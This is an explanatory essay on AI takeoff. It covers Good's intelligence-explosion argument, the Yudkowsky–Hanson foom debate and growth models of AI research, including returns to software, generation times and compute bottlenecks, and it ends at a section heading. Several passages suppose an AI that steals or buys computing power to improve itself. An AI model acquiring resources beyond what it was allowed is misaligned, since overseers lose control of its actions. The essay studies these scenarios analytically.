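# AI takeoff after a capability jump, and the physical limits on further growth

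## Two pictures of AI takeoff

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. No one has observed a takeoff, and estimates of its length range from minutes to centuries. Most of the disagreement concerns a feedback loop. Designing AI is skilled mental work, so an AI that is good at such work can help people build a better AI, which can help build the next.

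There are two common pictures of where the loop leads. In one, called "foom", AI improves itself so fast, in days to months, that outside limits do not slow it in time. In the other, AI makes a capability jump, meaning that its ability rises much more than it would have on the earlier trend in the same time. It then grows more slowly, because further progress has to wait for chips, electricity and physical work. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls foom probably the most controversial premise among the people who worry most about AI.

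### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, gave the loop its classic form. The argument of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, runs like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
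3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. The result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good left step 4 implicit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes it as a chain in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the last. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention humans need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. People often leave out that condition when they quote him, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) gives the full sentence. He also thought the machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, a forecast recorded in Vinge's *The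 Coming Technological Singularity*. He was wrong about the date, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

The problem is in step 5, because a chain of improvements can go on forever and still add up to little. Suppose each AI designs a successor, and the gains are 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, halving every round. Ability never rises more than about 21 percent above where it started. With a steady gain of 10 percent per round, ability more than doubles in eight rounds and passes a thousand times its starting level in 73. Those 73 rounds could take a century or a few months, depending on how long each round lasts. Good's paragraph gives neither the gain per round nor the length of a round.

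### The foom model

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did the most to turn Good's paragraph into a model. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the return on each round as the central unknown and illustrates it with a nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces, is above 1, and dies out if *k* is below 1. In the first reactor, in Chicago in December 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes.

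The neutron count grew that slowly only because some of the neutrons arrive late. About 0.6 percent of them come from the later decay of fission products, and the Chicago reactor's multiplication factor would not have exceeded 1 without them. If it had reached 1.0006 with only the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately during fission, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

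Yudkowsky (who adds that uranium is not intelligent and that he is not arguing by analogy) then describes three worlds:

- In the "fizzle", *k* is below 1. Each equal step in ability costs exponentially more computing, so reinvested gains shrink to nothing.
- In the "combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. AI speeds up the whole economy gradually, and no single AI matters much beside the rest of the world.
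- In the "explosion", *k* is well above 1 on prompt returns alone. The AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals more computing power, and reinvests the gains "without the need to build new chip factories first".

The last of these is foom. The phrase about factories matters most here because a chip factory, like a delayed neutron in a nuclear chain reaction, adds to growth only after some time.

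Yudkowsky's main evidence for such high prompt returns is evolution. Each step from earlier hominids to modern humans did not take exponentially longer than the last, so ability was not getting exponentially harder to add. Human progress has also come entirely from brains that could not use their own discoveries to grow larger, run faster or change their basic wiring, whereas an AI could. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares this difference to two ways of using the interest on a bond. Someone who spends the interest gains the same amount every year, while someone who buys more bonds with it gains a growing amount. Yudkowsky expected such a loop of self-improvement either to peter out or to accelerate explosively ("foom"), since growth at a pace comfortable for humans would need returns to diminish at just the right rate.

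Readers of that post objected at once. One wrote that the growth rate in a compound-interest equation can take any value, and that nothing in the equation separates fast from slow. Yudkowsky replied to another reader that the speeds people find normal are a narrow band among all possible speeds, so an AI's speed would probably fall outside it. His argument would be more convincing if an AI's starting speed were arbitrary. But as that reader answered, humans do all the work at first, and the AI then depends on the human economy for its parts, so early progress happens at human speed.

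The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the model into a single ratio in his book *Superintelligence*, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide, summarises:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In an invented example, a project has 100 researchers and each point of ability takes 50 researcher-years, so the project gains two points a year. AI then adds the work of 300 more researchers. If a point still takes 50 researcher-years, the project gains eight points a year. If the easy ideas have run out and a point takes 400, it gains one point a year, which is half the original rate despite four times the effort.

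Bostrom expected the top of the ratio to rise, first as money and talent poured in once AI reached human level, and later as the system passed the "crossover", the point after which its own work drives most of its improvement. He expected the bottom to hold steady or fall, because one last missing insight might unlock everything else, an AI might read the whole internet quickly, or its owners might buy more hardware. He concluded that takeoff would probably be "fast" (minutes to days) or "moderate" (months to years), though he could not rule out a "slow" one (decades or centuries). Foom, as defined above, runs from the long end of his fast range to the short end of his moderate one.

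The guide uses Google to illustrate how far an ordinary company is from crossover. If Google made web searches 10 percent faster, and its staff spent perhaps 0.5 percent of their working time searching, the improvement would save them 0.05 percent of that time, and the next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback would be too small to notice. The guide also calls Bostrom's case weak here because, although an increase in effort is plausible, the chapter doesn't establish how large it would be or how near crossover is. The guide suggests that the windfalls from cheap hardware and unread text would probably be mostly gone before AI reached human level. This has held up well for text, since developers trained language models on much of the internet long before those models could do research.

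Foom requires extremely fast growth. Thorstad (2024) notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that in one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite about three days later, at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such extreme claims need correspondingly strong evidence and that nobody has supplied it.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that AI could transform growth but doubts that the growth would happen inside one project. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which he and Yudkowsky debated this in 2008.

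Hanson opens with an imaginary company, UberTool, that asks investors for money. It will build tools that improve its own tools, keep the improvements to itself, and come out only when it can dominate most industries. What would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance? Hanson then offers a real case. Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team on that plan for years. In 1968 they showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that a tool needs thousands of small insights besides the few big ones, and those accumulate across a large community of builders and users. In a later essay, Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears?*, he adds that very lumpy advances, technologies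 that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each rare. Foom needs all of them together. (A commenter there replied that the first two go together, since an AI able to improve itself would produce lumpy progress. If so, one cannot just multiply the odds.)

Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart's loop ran through human brains, and that better tools helped the team without redesigning the people who used them. He thinks the history of economic growth is a poor guide for the same reason. Hanson replies that he is relying on economic ideas that researchers have tested for decades, while Yudkowsky is relying on a new theory of his own. Both objections have some force, because no historical case contains the loop that foom depends on. Hanson's precedents are therefore weaker evidence, and Yudkowsky has no precedents to cite.

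Hanson expects much to change. Yudkowsky cites his 1998 forecast of a world economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year, compared with more than twenty years today. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* discusses his more recent account, in which the transition to such an economy would last roughly a decade. His objection is therefore much more about who gets ahead, and by how much, than about whether growth speeds up. It does not depend on his forecast of when AI would arrive, which now looks much too late. Replying to Bostrom on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries".

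### A jump, then slower growth

Unlike Hanson's picture, in which growth is spread over many firms, the second can start inside a single one. For example, a laboratory might hand its research over to AI running on chips it already owns. Within months, the AI might find software improvements that human staff would have needed years to find. Once the easy improvements ran out, further ones would need larger experiments and longer training runs, which would require chips that nobody has made yet and power stations that nobody has built to run them. The laboratory would keep the ability it had gained, but its progress would slow.

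*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues for limits by examining the possible sources of growth. An AI could become many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more capable in days only through more hardware, more efficient hardware or more efficient software. New chips take months or years to arrive. An AI might rent or steal existing ones, but if training it already took one of the world's largest computers, there is no computer a thousand times larger to steal. The remaining source is software, where the essay argues that a sudden gain of that size is unlikely. Each redesign also needs a new training run. The essay's chip counts are badly out of date, but its reasoning does not depend much on them, because training runs have grown along with the supply of chips.

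A similar limit applies to the economy as a whole. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes a hypothetical economy that only writes think-pieces and constructs buildings, in which AI speeds up the writing. For example, if a project takes one week of writing and one week of building, instant writing cuts it from two weeks to one, and further improvements in writing save no more time.

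Fast growth that later flattens is common. Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model had it reaching infinity in 2026, but the United Nations projection he cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Ord agrees that explosive growth in AI would probably be the early part of an S-shaped curve. But he argues that if the curve flattens only many orders of magnitude above its starting point, the explosive model will have been right about nearly everything that mattered.

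The two pictures have more in common than their supporters tend to admit, since the first burst of improvement ends in both. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the "immediately accessible improvements run out", but he thinks that by then the AI would be clever enough to get new hardware by some faster route than a chip factory. People who expect a slowdown think the first burst ends before AI reaches that point. Much therefore depends on how far AI can improve through software alone before it needs anything new from the physical world. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this question, holding the amount of hardware constant. If software progress can feed on itself with fixed hardware, a shortage of chips would not prevent AI from becoming very powerful very quickly.

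### Level, pace and effect

Part of the disagreement arises because the same words can describe a jump in AI's level of ability or a jump in its pace of improvement. Suppose AI ability stands at 100 on some index and rises 10 points a month. In one scenario, it leaps overnight to 160 and then continues to rise 10 points a month. In another, the pace increases to 40 points a month without any overnight leap. Both reach 180 after two months, so a measurement taken only then could not distinguish them. After a year, the first stands at 280 and the second at 580.

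Fast growth is also different from discontinuous growth. A quantity that doubles every day grows smoothly, yet it is about a thousand times larger after ten days. A one-off leap of 5 percent is discontinuous but too small to matter much. So evidence that AI has always improved smoothly counts against sudden leaps, but it does not rule out very rapid growth.

AI's abilities can grow faster or slower than its effects on the world. An AI might design a drug in an afternoon, but the trial would still take years. On the other hand, a self-driving truck that needs a human on board for one trip in a hundred saves almost no wages, and a small further improvement saves nearly all of them. Hanson and Yudkowsky were partly measuring different things. Hanson's history of growth tracks population and the use of resources, while Yudkowsky's tracks the power to find good designs. Forethought's *Preparing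 for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. This is a claim about technology in the world, and progress of that kind takes more than a capable AI.

"Slower" is the word that causes the most trouble. Say the index rises 10 points a month on the old trend and 60 a month during the jump. Afterwards growth could be slower in any of these senses:

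| Meaning of "slower" | Growth after the jump | What could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than during the jump | 30 points a month | AI researchers keep finding improvements, but many of them wait for chips |
| Back to the old trend | 10 points a month | The jump was a one-off gain, and the old inputs set the pace again |
| Below the old trend | 4 points a month | The jump used up ideas or spare chips that would have fed later growth |

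Growth of 30 points a month is still three times the old trend, and people living through it would call it an acceleration. They would call 4 points a month stagnation, though at a much higher level than before the jump. A forecast that AI will "slow down after the jump" fits both cases, so from here on we state the rate we are comparing against whenever we use the term.

Whether growth returns to trend after a jump also depends on the unit. Growth rates usually refer to relative growth, as Thorstad notes, so going from 1 to 2 counts the same as going from 2 to 4. If capability grows by 10 points a month both before and after a jump from 100 to 160, growth is back to trend in points but has fallen from 10 percent a month to about 6 percent.

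### Effective compute

There is no agreed scale for intelligence, so researchers often measure effective compute, which is easier. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. If a company has 100,000 chips and rewrites its software to do the same work with half the computing, it has the effective compute of 200,000 chips running the old software. If it then buys 900,000 more chips and makes the software another 50 times as efficient, it has 10 times the original number of chips and 100 times the original efficiency, so its effective compute has grown 1,000 times, or three orders of magnitude.

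Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, or about twenty doublings. That would take twenty years at one doubling a year, or less than two years at one a month. If the number of chips stayed fixed, the whole increase would have to come from software. A thousandfold increase in chips would reduce the gain needed from software to a factor of a thousand.

Ord's model uses the same product for AI labour, multiplying the computing power that goes into research by the efficiency of the AI that runs on it. This avoids having to measure intelligence, but as he says, the model therefore describes an explosion of efficiency or labour and not strictly one of intelligence. A thousand times the effective compute might run a thousand times as many copies of an AI researcher, but it does not make any of them a thousand times as clever, and Thorstad reasonably asks what that would mean. *Hard Takeoff*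 contains a guess that, for an AI of middling sophistication, 10,000 times the computing power might speed up its improvement only tenfold.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Ord notes that these companies increasingly talk about using AI to design its successor. So far, that process still depends on people. Ord's examples of AI helping to build AI are minor and partial: it has found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a faster way to multiply matrices, helped write code for new systems, and run experiments to improve them. This falls short of Bostrom's crossover, the point at which the system's own work would drive most of its improvement.

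## The equations behind a jump, a plateau and an explosion

A short equation captures the chain of improvements in Good's argument, and one number in it determines whether growth slows, holds steady or explodes. Let $A$ stand for the level of AI software, measured for example by how much useful work an AI does with each unit of computing. Suppose its speed of improvement depends on the level it has already reached:

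$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{m}$$

The left side is how fast $A$ is rising at a given moment. The constant $c$ sets the overall pace, and the exponent $m$ sets the strength of the feedback. If $m$ is 0, $A$ gains the same amount every year, whatever its level. If $m$ is 1, doubling the level doubles the speed, so $A$ grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If $m$ is above 1, doubling the level more than doubles the speed, so its yearly percentage growth keeps rising.

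In this table $A$ starts at 1 and $c$ is 0.5 per year:

| Exponent $m$ | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 3.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 16 | 1,600 |

After one year the rows are so close that we could not tell them apart with a noisy measurement. At exactly four years the bottom row becomes infinite, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects real AI to reach that point, and treats the infinity as a sign that the equation must stop applying before then.

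Each doubling takes $2^{1-m}$ times as long as the one before. With $m$ at 0.5, that is 41 percent longer every time. With $m$ at 1.5, it is 29 percent shorter, so the doublings take 14, 10, 7 months and so on, and all of them together fit into four years. World population's doubling time also shortened for a long time, as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took roughly 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

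Economists call $m$ an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1 percent change in an input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes growth with an elasticity below 1 as "fizzling out", an elasticity of exactly 1 as a knife-edge, and anything above 1 as a self-sustaining acceleration.

### The research equation

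To find out what $m$ might be for AI, one has to say how research works. Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,E^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

$E$ is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and $\delta$ is their productivity. The other two symbols describe two ways in which research yields less than expected.

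The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make only 1.5 times as much progress, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way. The exponent $\beta$ (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already made and can't repeat: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

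Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate, $\delta E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. If the number of researchers stays fixed, this rate falls as $A$ rises. With invented values of $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.75$, growth slows by a factor of about 1.7 each time $A$ doubles, and a laboratory needs 2.4 times as many researchers to restore its old growth rate. Industries from farming to semiconductors have had to keep adding researchers to keep growth steady.

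When AI does the research, effort equals effective compute, which is the hardware $H$ times the software efficiency $A$, so $E = HA$. Each doubling of $A$ then doubles the research workforce without any hiring. In the example, growth still slows, because keeping it steady takes 2.4 times the workforce but each doubling provides only 2 times. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the requirement drops to 1.8 times, so progress speeds up.

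Putting $HA$ in place of $E$ gives the general rule:

$$\text{growth rate of } A = \delta\,H^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

With hardware fixed, the growth rate rises with $A$ only if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. In other words, progress accelerates only if

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

This ratio $r$ is the returns to software research. The result is the first equation again, with $m = 1 + \lambda - \beta$.

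The ratio is useful because one can estimate it without knowing $\lambda$ or $\beta$ separately. If effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, $r$ equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if research effort doubles every 12 months and efficiency every 10, $r$ is 1.2. Equivalently, $r$ is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is the total over time, and Davidson and colleagues count 200 people working for a year as twice the input of 100. By Tadepalli's count, published central estimates of $r$ run from about 0.8 to 4, and most are above 1.

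Some economists worry that people who study AI risk rely too heavily on Jones's equation, partly because Jones shares their interests (*Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*). Evidence that individual products get harder to improve does not show that overall progress gets harder, since firms can drop a product once it becomes hard to improve and start on a new one. If AI research works like this, a $\beta$ measured within one method would be too high for the field, and the resulting $r$ would be too low.

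### A jump in pace

The research equation can also describe what follows a jump. Imagine a laboratory whose software doubles in efficiency once a year. One day it replaces its staff with AI that does 32 times as much research. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, progress becomes 8 times as fast ($32^{0.6} = 8$), so the next doubling takes about six weeks. What happens afterwards depends on $\beta$, and on whether the AI workforce keeps growing with its own efficiency:

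| Research effort after the jump | $\beta$ | $r$ | Time to reach 16 times the efficiency | Time to reach a million times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 0.75 | – | 15 months | 6,000 years |
| Grows with efficiency | 0.75 | 0.8 | 7 months | 8 years |
| Grows with efficiency | 0.6 | 1 | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| Grows with efficiency | 0.5 | 1.2 | 5 months | 17 months |

Without feedback, the burst ends quickly. By the time efficiency has risen sixteenfold, the laboratory's progress has fallen back to one doubling a year and keeps slowing.

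In the row with $r$ at 0.8, growth slows from the first day because $r$ is below 1, but it takes twenty doublings to fall back to the old pace of one doubling a year. By then efficiency is a million times higher. So evidence that $r$ is below 1 would count against an explosion but not against a very large gain. Over the first sixteenfold gain in efficiency, the size of the initial speed-up matters far more than whether $r$ is above or below 1.

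All of these cases hold hardware fixed. AI could also improve chips, or raise economic output and so fund more research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model these feedback loops together and find that growth becomes explosive if their combined strength overcomes diminishing returns. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. An $r$ below 1 for software alone therefore doesn't rule out explosive growth, although a feedback loop that requires making new chips will be slower than one that involves only software.

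### Adding a ceiling

So far nothing stops $A$ from rising for ever. The usual way to add a ceiling $K$ is to multiply growth by a term that shrinks as $A$ approaches it:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A\left(1-\frac{A}{K}\right)$$

When $A$ is 1 percent of the ceiling, the term in brackets is 0.99 and growth looks exponential. The growth rate falls to half its initial value at half the ceiling and to a tenth at 90 percent, which produces the S-curve. Ord points out that growth might slow because software is approaching perfection, or because a system has become so large or complicated that further improvement stalls well short of any optimum.

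The same term can turn an explosion into a plateau. With $m$ at 1.5, the growth rate rises until $A$ reaches a third of the ceiling, then falls. In this version, $A$ accelerates for almost the whole climb.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add the ceiling differently. They assume that $r$ falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. If $r$ starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 24 doublings away (a factor of about 17 million), $r$ falls by 0.05 per doubling and reaches 1 after four. Under their median assumption about duplicated effort, if the first doubling takes one month, the fifth takes 0.9 months, the thirteenth 1.4 months and the twenty-first about 18 months. The acceleration would be hard to notice, since the first twelve doublings take about a year, as they would at a steady one per month.

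Two models with the same ceiling can therefore predict very different growth below it, so knowing the ceiling would not tell us when growth starts to slow. Davidson and Houlden say that their assumption about how $r$ falls could be badly wrong in either direction.

### Why the length of each round matters

The equations above assume, for simplicity, that every improvement feeds back instantly. In practice, a laboratory has to design a new system, train it and put it to work before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and most of his new results come from accounting for it.

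The idea that shrinking rounds could lead to a singularity is old. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, estimated that the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He assumed that this rate depended on the number of computer scientists, so adding an AI workforce as large as the human one would cut the halving time to two years. A fixed yearly budget would buy more and more AI researchers as they got cheaper. His equations reach infinity after 4.6 years if a year's budget buys, at the starting price, as much research capacity as the whole human field. If it buys only a hundredth as much, they reach infinity after 21.5 years, which is less than five times as long.

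Solomonoff did not believe the infinity was real. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he instead forecast at least hundredfold growth over about eleven years.

Ord retells the story with rounder numbers. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point there have been infinitely many doublings.

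Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, because that is how long it takes to build and test anything new:

| Doubling | Length with no floor | Finished at | Length with a 3-month floor | Finished at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 months | month 24 | 24 months | month 24 |
| 2nd | 12 months | month 36 | 12 months | month 36 |
| 3rd | 6 months | month 42 | 6 months | month 42 |
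| 4th | 3 months | month 45 | 3 months | month 45 |
| 5th | 6 weeks | month 46.5 | 3 months | month 48 |
| 10th | 34 hours | just before month 48 | 3 months | month 63 |
| 20th | 2 minutes | just before month 48 | 3 months | month 93 |

The two versions are identical for almost four years. Then, in the version without a floor, AI designs and builds a new generation of computers in two minutes, which is hard to believe. With the floor, speed is only 32 times its starting level at month 48 and never becomes infinite. But it still grows sixteenfold a year from then on, and passes a million times its starting level before the end of year eight.

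Ord turns this into a theorem. Let $T_n$ be the time that round $n$ takes, and $\Delta A_n$ the gain from that round. Then $A$ reaches infinity in finite time if, and only if, both of these hold:

- The times $T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \dots$ add up to a finite total.
- The gains $\Delta A_1 + \Delta A_2 + \Delta A_3 + \dots$ add up to infinity.

Each round adds a finite amount, so reaching infinity takes infinitely many rounds. These rounds can fit into a finite time only if their durations shrink towards zero.

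The rounds also have to shorten fast enough. If round $n$ takes one year divided by $n$, the rounds last 12 months, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on. These times approach zero, but their total grows without limit. After ten years the loop would have run more than 12,000 times, and $A$ would still be finite, however large the gains had been. If the rounds shorten only slightly faster, with round $n$ taking one year divided by $n^{1.01}$, their total time is finite, and even tiny, diminishing gains are enough for a singularity. Ord concludes that singular growth depends mostly on shortening the rounds and very little on getting more out of each one.

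A shrinking doubling time is easy to confuse with a shrinking generation time. If a laboratory releases one new system a year, and each improves on the last by a factor of 2, then 4, 16 and 256, the average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5. The generation time stays at one year, so there can be no singularity. The fourth system is still more than 32,000 times as good as the starting point, and for anyone worried about losing control of AI, it may not matter much that the gain is finite.

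The theorem does matter for interpreting the evidence. If AI improved by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, anyone using the simple power-law equation would expect a singularity. Ord shows that this pattern could continue forever without producing one. More generally, measurements over a limited period cannot show where the curve ends up unless the form of the equation is already known. He suggests watching how quickly and how far generation times can fall.

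### Ord's phases

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might take only seconds to rewrite the program that surrounds it, but better methods of initial training take months to develop, and a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines would take decades. The fast loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to stop producing gains unless the slower parts improve too.

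If there is both a floor on generation time and a ceiling on ability, he expects something like this:

1. Human researchers do the work, and AI improves exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter, and growth accelerates.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, now at machine speed.
4. AI approaches the ceiling, and growth flattens out.

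The example with the three-month floor passes from the second phase to the third at month 45. Someone who had seen only the second phase could fit a curve that pointed to a singularity, and that curve would have been accurate until month 45.

The third phase depends on two further assumptions: that each round multiplies ability by a fixed factor, and that growth reaches the floor before the ceiling. If each round adds a fixed amount instead, growth at the floor is linear. If the ceiling in the example had been five times the starting level, growth would have flattened before the rounds got down to three months, and there would have been no machine-speed phase.

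### When one input holds back the rest

The research equation treats effort as a single quantity, but AI research needs both thinking and computing power for experiments. What happens if AI makes thinking almost free while the supply of chips stays fixed? The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the standard formula. With two inputs $X$ and $Z$ of equal weight, output is

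$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}Z^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

This looks forbidding, but for σ = 0.5 it reduces to

$$Y = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{X}+\frac{1}{Z}}$$

When both inputs are 1, output is 1. If $Z$ stays at 1, raising $X$ to 10 increases output to 1.8, and raising it to 100 increases output to 1.98. As $X$ grows without limit, $1/X$ approaches zero and output approaches 2. The same arithmetic applies to the hypothetical economy of think-pieces and buildings, where even instant writing only halved the length of each project.

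Other values of σ give very different answers:

| σ | Output when $X$ is 100 | Output when $X$ is a million | Output when $X$ is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | unlimited |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | unlimited |

In the long run, σ = 1 is the dividing line, because the scarce input caps output when σ is below 1. But the cap rises steeply as σ approaches 1. Research effort can grow at most 2-fold when σ is 0.5, 16-fold when it is 0.8, and 512-fold when it is 0.9, which is a weak constraint. Knowing that computing and thinking are "complements" (σ below 1) is therefore not enough to tell how tightly the scarce input limits research. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ for AI companies also fall on opposite sides of 1.

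Whitfill and Wu work out what each case means for an explosion driven by software alone:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar one, $r > 1$.
- If σ is exactly 1, only the weight of thinking counts. With equal weights, an $r$ of 1.2 shrinks to an effective 0.6. (Davidson and Houlden assume σ = 1 and build this weight into their $r$.)
- If σ is below 1, an explosion requires $\beta$ to be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion too.

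These conditions describe where growth ends up, but it can accelerate for a while before the cap takes hold. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and they think spurts are likely because AI will help with some parts of building AI more than with others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI improves only one of them. Even if that process comes to need no computing at all, the total falls only by half. A spurt can also end because one component has little room left to improve. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50 percent efficient, it can become at most twice as efficient. These limits are enough to explain a capability jump followed by slower growth.

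The scarce input might also be people. Tadepalli criticises the standard research equation for adding up researchers as if they were interchangeable. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's alternative, research consists of many tasks, some of which AI can do and the rest of which only humans can do. If σ between tasks is below 1, the human tasks limit research output, however many copies of the AI there are.

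But this cap rises as AI becomes more capable, because humans can leave the automated tasks and concentrate on the shrinking set that remains. With σ at 0.5 and unlimited AI labour, research output can reach 4 times the all-human level when AI does half the tasks, 100 times when it does 90 percent, and 10,000 times when it does 99 percent. An explosion therefore requires AI to become efficient fast enough to keep enlarging its own workforce, and capable fast enough to keep taking over human tasks. The slower of these two improvements sets the pace. Efficiency gains alone would leave research limited by the tasks humans still do, while a fixed supply of AI labour would have to cover more and more tasks if only capability improved.

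### How the scale can make a jump appear or vanish

The shape of every curve so far depends on the units of $A$. Suppose an index of AI ability doubles every month for ten months, from 1 to 1,024. On an ordinary chart, the line is almost flat for the first five months, but the last month adds 512 points, more than the previous nine months together, so the growth looks like a sudden jump. On a logarithmic chart, where each doubling takes up the same height, the line is straight.

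The reverse can also happen. If the index leaps from 2 to 16 in the second month and then goes back to doubling, a logarithmic chart shows a clear step. The step is too small to see on an ordinary chart that runs up to 4,096, where the index now ends. Since a capability jump is a rise well above the earlier trend, people who draw the trend on different scales can disagree about whether one has happened, even when they agree on every data point.

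Neither scale is the correct one. Ord's example is chess, where researchers usually report progress in Elo points and find that programs improve at a roughly constant rate. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning. A program that gains 100 Elo points every year also multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8 every year, so its progress is linear on one scale and exponential on the other.

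A singularity is more robust to a change of scale than a step, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. But a singularity can still vanish on a scale that has a maximum. Suppose an AI's success rate on a kind of task goes from 90 percent to 99 percent to 99.9 percent. The success rate seems to be levelling off, but the average number of tasks per failure goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000, which looks like an explosion. If the AI ever became perfect, that number would be infinite, though nothing strange would have happened in the world. Ord warns that the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR, the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, behaves somewhat like this. It could become infinite while the AI still lacked abilities that the tasks do not test, such as learning continuously or being creative.

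Most of these models track efficiency, and Cunningham and colleagues argue that efficiency can accelerate while capability does not, if each further gain in efficiency adds less capability than the last. The acceleration could also be limited to certain tasks. AI might improve quickly at optimising code, where a computer can check the result, and much more slowly at work that is hard to check. The equations for an explosion in efficiency would then hold exactly, but there would be little sign of the explosion in the rest of the economy.

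## What could make AI capability jump

In the worked examples so far, a laboratory replaced its researchers with AI and immediately made progress eight times as fast. Whether such a jump could happen depends on its cause. The three main candidates are computing power that already exists but lacks the right program, a new and far more efficient kind of AI, and the automation of the last steps in research that still need people.

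### Spare hardware

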